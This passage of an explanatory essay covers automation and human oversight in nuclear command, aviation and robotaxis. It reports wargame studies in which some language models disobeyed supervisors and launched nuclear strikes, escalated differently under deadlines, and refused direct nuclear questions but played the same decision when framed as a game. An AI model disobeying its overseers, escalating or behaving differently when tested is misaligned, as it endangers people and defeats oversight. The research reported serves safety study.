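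The models are now old, and one was a base model without the usual safety training. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes a 2025 experiment, *Nuclear Deployed* by Xu and colleagues, with 12 newer models. In simulations, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning didn't remove the problem.

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate crisis game at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program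 occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was accidental.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game, and in the other two, GPT-5.2 made severe choices that the accident rule pushed to the maximum. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

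GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of its eight matches. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it dangerously passive, if anything. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for violence rather than a firm limit, but acknowledges that outsiders can't confirm this.

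The game probably encouraged escalation. It had winners and losers, and in some scenarios the players were told that their opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. No humans played the same games for comparison, and people might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game where nobody can die.

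In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint with a simpler method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose from a short list of options. They changed which country the model was advising and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each one five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

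Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from how the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in 28 percent of such games. But GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used one in 64 percent of Payne's games, so counting doesn't explain the whole difference. A model that answers a single question also has no opponent provoking it and no match to lose.

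The benchmark also found that models often gave inconsistent advice, which may matter more to an officer seeking it. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would have no way of knowing that the next answer might be the opposite. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

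Details of the question changed the answers too. The models chose nuclear threats or attacks 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that the gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. Some other effects are harder to justify. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, set up a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons and could win without risking retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models chose to launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

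Instructions can also make the models escalate less. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), an experiment based on a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated much less when the prompt emphasised norms and more when it encouraged coercion. The experiment counted economic pressure and hostile speeches as escalation, so the results are weak evidence about nuclear war.

These experiments can't predict what a model would do in a real crisis, and Payne notes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. Only a few of the experiments compare models with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues used a simulated conflict between the United States and China to make that comparison, and found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Even so, the studies together give strong reason not to rely on a model's advice just because it was cautious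 in one set of tests.

### Petrov's judgement and the Dead Hand

The most famous decision to distrust a nuclear warning was made by a human, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air-defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and a wrong warning might have led Soviet leaders to launch their own.

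Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He knew that the Soviet military had rushed the satellites into service, and ground radars showed no sign of an attack. Investigators later found that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Unlike the Patriot crew, he had a separate set of radars with independent errors, an engineer's knowledge of the system's weaknesses, and minutes to think about why the United States would attack in such a strange way. Even so, he later said that he had been only about 50 percent sure. He also thought that his colleagues, who had purely military training, might have passed the warning on in his place.

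Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. The incident shows that a person can question whether a warning makes sense, which the satellite system could not do, but a single success doesn't show that people reliably catch such errors.

Two years later, the Soviet Union put into service a system that moved some of this judgement to machines. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) explains that the leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It then used light, radiation and shock-wave sensors to check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command. If it detected explosions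 and the high command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers had considered a version of Perimeter without the officers, but the military rejected it. The officers were the last human check, though perhaps a weak one, because they would have been cut off underground with sensors indicating a nuclear attack and no superiors to consult. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed.

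The system's supporters had a serious argument that it made war less likely. Leaders who fear that a first strike will destroy their ability to respond have to decide within minutes whether to believe a warning. If retaliation is certain, they can wait to see whether any missiles land. Perimeter could therefore give someone in Petrov's position more time. It might also deter an attack. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites, suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when people have less control over carrying it out. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Having less control would also make a false alarm harder to stop.

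### What nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that the Chinese government's summary included the same point as the American one. It was the first such statement by the two countries, but it included no details on how either would keep the promise.

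Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements, whose wording varies:

| State | What it says people will control |
|---|---|
| United States (May 2026) | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, with a human in the loop "in all cases" |
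| Britain and France (2022) | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in nuclear matters |
| China (2024 and 2025) | The decision to use nuclear weapons; people bear ultimate responsibility for weapons |
| India (February 2026) | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |

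The differences in wording matter because Petrov's job was to assess a warning, not to decide whether to launch. A government could replace an officer like him with software and still keep a promise that covers only the final decision. The president would then be deciding based on a warning that no person had checked. The American, British and French wording is broader and would cover Petrov's job, since assessing a warning is critical to informing the decision.

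Even the broader wording leaves a lot undefined. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a computer's assessment is formally in the loop, as the Patriot crew was. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found that governments had no shared definition of terms such as "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce their promises as of July 2026.

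The subject came up again when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. In the vaguer Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted from the Xinhua news agency, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

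On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February with no agreed successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

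The distrust that pushes rival armies to automate also makes it hard for the United States and China to agree on AI rules, as Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS pointed out in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that the two countries had not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided which military actions count as major.

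## What happened when software had authority over aircraft and cars?

Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons are hard to test without a crisis. Civil aircraft and cars provide better evidence about what happens when software takes control, because onboard recorders log what the software did and investigators publish their findings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The engines' thrust could push the nose up further, and if the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

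Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots, most of whom had never heard of MCAS.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing gave MCAS more power. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speed and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

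The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment sometimes damage them. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each push, not to the total.

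Boeing had already built a safer version for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Pushes | One per activation | Repeated |
| Strength | Limited, so pilots could counter it more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees per push |
| How to turn it off | Pull back on the stick | Cut electrical power to the stabiliser motor |

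Boeing relied on pilots to catch MCAS failures on the MAX. It assumed they would treat a faulty MCAS activation as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already trained for, and respond within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

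MCAS did not move the stabiliser especially fast. In the two crashes that followed, its first push lasted nine or ten seconds, at about a quarter of a degree per second. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have had to correct about one degree, while one who took ten seconds would have had to correct 2.5 degrees. The original limit would have ended each push at 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot reacted.

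The pilots' main difficulty was understanding what was happening. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that might cause it. On a real flight, a bad sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crew had to find one fault among several apparent emergencies.

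### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser motor. When the captain switched the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported several warnings but didn't mention cutting the power.

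A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, both crews took about eight seconds to respond. Simulator tests after the crash showed that the control column became too heavy to move after two pushes that the pilot didn't counter.

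On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suddenly read 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the sensor on the other side. Boeing had by then told airlines how to stop a runaway stabiliser, and the crew cut the power to it after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time. But the stabiliser was still tilted too far, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The power was apparently back on about half a minute before the crash, since the NTSB found that the pilots then gave two brief electrical commands to raise the nose. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

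Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the Florida company that supplied the sensor, as well as Boeing. But they concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with a backup. The crew on the 28 October flight was able to stop MCAS, but they had a third pilot who could think about the problem while the other two flew.

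The checks on the ground also failed. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know that it used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly or that a test pilot had failed to counter it. On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who didn't know about the stronger version agreed. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times. The committee found that the information had reached separate groups within the FAA, none of which had complete information about the system.

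Regulators grounded the MAX until Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so hard that pilots can't counter it with the control column.

### Qantas flight 72

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, a computer can usually ignore the one that disagrees with the others. The Airbus A330 has three units that supply flight data, including the angle of attack, but one faulty unit still caused an A330 to pitch down in 2008.

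The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the units began sending brief false readings, or "spikes". Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

The computers were designed to filter out spikes by using an earlier reading for 1.2 seconds after detecting one, but another spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended. flyingpenguin's blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the bureau's finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 84 million hours without a failure to show that the failure rate was no higher than one in 28 million hours. The bureau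 identified two other flights on which a data unit had failed in the same way without pitching the aircraft down.

Everyone survived, partly because the fault was brief. FlightGlobal reported that the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a fastened seatbelt against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. MCAS, by contrast, pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time and left the stabiliser tilted afterwards.

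The Qantas crew also had far more height to recover in than the MAX crews, who had just taken off. They still had to deal with false stall and overspeed warnings, as Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes, and they didn't know whether the aircraft would dive again. They diverted to Learmonth, an airfield on the Australian coast, and landed safely. Airbus later redesigned the software so that one faulty unit couldn't cause another dive.

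Both aircraft had other sensors that were working correctly. On the MAX, MCAS didn't use the second sensor. The A330 had a much stronger check, because its computers compared readings from three data units, but a flaw in the comparison software meant it failed to catch a rare pattern of errors.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour, according to the NTSB.

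The car had enough time to stop. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was just over 110 metres away. Assuming a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 33 metres to stop.

The software didn't brake because it couldn't predict where the woman crossing the road was going. It reclassified her several times, switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time this happened, the software treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movements. It also couldn't classify a person as a pedestrian if they were crossing outside a crosswalk.

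The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then the car was about 24 metres away and couldn't stop in time, but hard braking could have reduced its speed to about 25 miles per hour. Instead, the software waited one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called "action suppression", because the software often raised false alarms and they didn't want the car to brake hard for each one. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

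The delay reduced wrong vetoes (f in the earlier formula), but it also reduced the share of errors caught (c) in emergencies, when the loss from an error is greatest. Uber accepted this because the operator was supposed to brake if necessary.

The car's operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. She began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

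The car, a Volvo, came with an emergency braking system designed by a company other than Uber. Uber had disabled it because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber may have had a good engineering reason to turn it off, but doing so left a distracted person as the only check on software that Uber knew was unreliable.

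### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

The other driver fled. The taxi had stopped, but its software wrongly concluded that something had hit it from the side. It was programmed to pull over after such a collision to avoid blocking traffic, so it drove about 20 feet towards the kerb at up to 7 miles per hour, dragging the woman. She survived with severe injuries.

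The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal road safety regulator and tried to show them a video of the whole event, but connection problems interrupted it. Nobody told the officials that the taxi had dragged the woman, and Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator also left this out. The California department said it found out from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped all its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 of them to change the software.

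A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It didn't find that staff had set out to deceive regulators at the meetings. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

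The California department had the authority to take Cruise's cars off the road, and it did so within hours or days of deciding that they were dangerous. But it got much of its information from Cruise, so the company could weaken the check without breaking into any computer or disobeying an order.

### A fleet as a single agent

Each Uber or Cruise car ran the same software as others in its fleet, so a fault that investigators found in one car was present in many. A robotaxi company can also change how thousands of cars drive with one update. It therefore makes sense to treat a fleet as a single agent with the combined power of all its cars.

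At its 2026 pace, Waymo's software drives about 200 million miles a year. The average American driver covers about 13,500, so the software drives as much as about 15,000 people combined. One person who drove that much would deserve far more scrutiny than an ordinary driver, even with an excellent record.

The cars also depend on the same remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software was supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stopped in the road while they waited. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

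A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis and 70 remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, each taxi needs help once every two hours, so about eight requests arrive each minute and keep only about four assistants busy.

Now suppose that, in a power cut, each taxi requests advice again after every two minutes of driving. The assistants can still release only 140 taxis a minute, so only about 280 (140 × 2) are driving at any moment. The assistants are dealing with another 70. The remaining 650, most of the fleet, are stuck waiting for nearly five minutes each time, even if every assistant gives perfect advice.

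After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This reduces the number of requests to human assistants, but also removes a human check from some crossings. The effect on safety depends on how often the assistants were correcting mistakes.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

A recall of driverless cars usually means updating their software rather than taking them to a garage. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In 2026, its cars had trouble with floods and roadworks.

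In May, Waymo recalled cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. The next day, it took its taxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve how they handled construction zones.

In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars using its fifth-generation driving system. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area led to the recall. Some cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp, and others entered closed lanes at speed. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might recognise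 it but give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November, three of them drove into the same construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo's earlier fixes and despite an earlier restriction. Its freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that the cars detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states.

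A shared fault would explain why three cars made the same mistake. If one human driver in 1,000 would enter a particular road closure, and drivers decided independently, the chance that three given drivers would all enter it is one in a billion. Real drivers aren't fully independent, but three cars with the same program and similar views of the road are far more likely than three human drivers to make the same choice.

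Waymo still has a much better injury record on city streets than human drivers. The recalls show another advantage of fleets, since a successful update corrects every car, while a person who learns to stop for school buses improves only their own driving. California can also restrict a whole fleet with one order, but it would have to find and penalise careless human drivers one by one.

These advantages depend on someone noticing the fault and on the fix working. Waymo's first fix for its construction-zone problem evidently didn't work well enough, and the company put the cars back on freeways before anyone discovered this.

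### When is it safe to stop?

When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can usually stop the car, which removes the car's kinetic energy and gives people time to work out what went wrong. An aircraft has to keep moving through the air to stay up, so its computers can't all switch off until help arrives. After the first dive, the Qantas crew still had to fly for about 50 minutes before landing safely.

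Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it goes into a safe state when something breaks, and "fail-operational" if it keeps working despite the fault. Cars can often be fail-safe, but aircraft have to be largely fail-operational. Parts of an aircraft's software can still be fail-safe. For example, the redesigned MCAS turns itself off when its sensors disagree, which is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

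Stopping isn't always safe for a car either. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop, so a taxi stopped in a freeway lane just beyond a bend may get hit from behind. On city streets, a stopped taxi can block an ambulance. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reported that San Francisco officials grew angry as Waymo's taxis repeatedly got in the way of emergency vehicles.

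Cruise's rule that a taxi should pull over after a collision was meant to avoid that problem. The rule would have been sensible after most minor collisions, but a taxi with a person under it needed to stay where it was. No single response is safe in every case, so the software still has to judge the situation correctly when its judgement is most doubtful.

The number of cars also matters, because hundreds of taxis waiting at dark traffic lights can block the routes that fire engines need during the same emergency, while one is only a nuisance. California's 2026 rules try to address this by letting emergency officials tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company can comply only if its cars can move, and many of Waymo's couldn't when the traffic lights went out.

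## Does a human in the loop really check the machine?

Software can misjudge a situation just when a mistake would do the most harm, so armies and companies often promise that a person will approve what it does. Whether that person is a real check depends on what they know and can do. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer deciding on a strike at 2:47 a.m. An ally's AI model has proposed the target with a confidence score of 0.94. The supporting evidence comes from 16 hours of work by analysts the officer has never met. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser.

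To check the proposal, the officer would need:

- Evidence that doesn't come from the machine, such as a fresh photograph or a report from someone who can see the target.
- Enough time to examine that evidence.
- The competence to tell a good target from a bad one, and to know what kinds of mistake the software makes.
- The authority to refuse.
- No penalty for refusing. If officers get into trouble for missed targets but not for approving wrong ones that the software recommended, most of them will learn to approve.

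Meeting most of these conditions may not be enough for a human to check the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to think, but it had almost no independent evidence.

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and one person reviews them in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, the reviewer has less than 29 seconds for each. The reviewer could instead glance at each proposal for ten seconds and use the rest of the shift to study 31 of them for ten minutes each, but that only helps if a ten-second glance is enough to identify the proposals that most need study.

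### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the best-known attempt to define it, proposing two conditions they called tracking and tracing.

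Tracking means that the system's behavior must depend on the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and on the facts relevant to those reasons. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. A weapon would fail this condition if its designers relied on the commander to know its limits, while the commander assumed the designers had dealt with them.

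Liu and Xu explain that the conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects coming straight at the ship, in a sector chosen by a captain who knows the gun's weaknesses, might meet both with nobody in the loop. A weapon may fail both even when an officer clicks "approve" for every target, if the officer cannot assess the targets. But the conditions are hard to use as a test because they don't specify how reliably a system has to respond to reasons, or how well the responsible person has to understand it.

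### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random.

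People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people with a little knowledge believe they understand AI but don't yet know its limits.

However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The advice was often right, and many participants had good reason to listen to it. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of only 2.65 right, hardly better than guessing.

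Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, by estimate. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure doesn't separate people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

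The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested. The comparison group made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Neither group was tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life.

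People did much worse in an experiment that gave them less information. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant then made a final judgement and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its responses were random.

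In the laboratory, participants reversed their judgement 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. Online, they reversed it 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Following a random adviser lowers accuracy because someone who is right 65 percent of the time is also right in about 65 percent of the cases where the adviser disagrees. The robot's appearance made little difference online, where even a version that gave its opinions only in a text box changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

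The cadets had a guide to check the advice against, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. That may account for much of the gap, although the tasks and the people also differed. Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it.

People also rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. The system's answer helped them most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But even with its help they were less accurate on average than the system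 alone, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that people found easier to match, showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

Some approvals require moral judgement as well as close attention. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice. Robots and humans were almost equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed again.

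The dilemma had no correct answer, so cadets who changed their minds weren't making an error. The study also had no group without an adviser, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. Still, people often want a human in the loop so that a human's values guide the decision. If the machine's recommendation can temporarily change the reviewer's values, the reviewer isn't fully independent of it.

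### Does adding a person improve the decision?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

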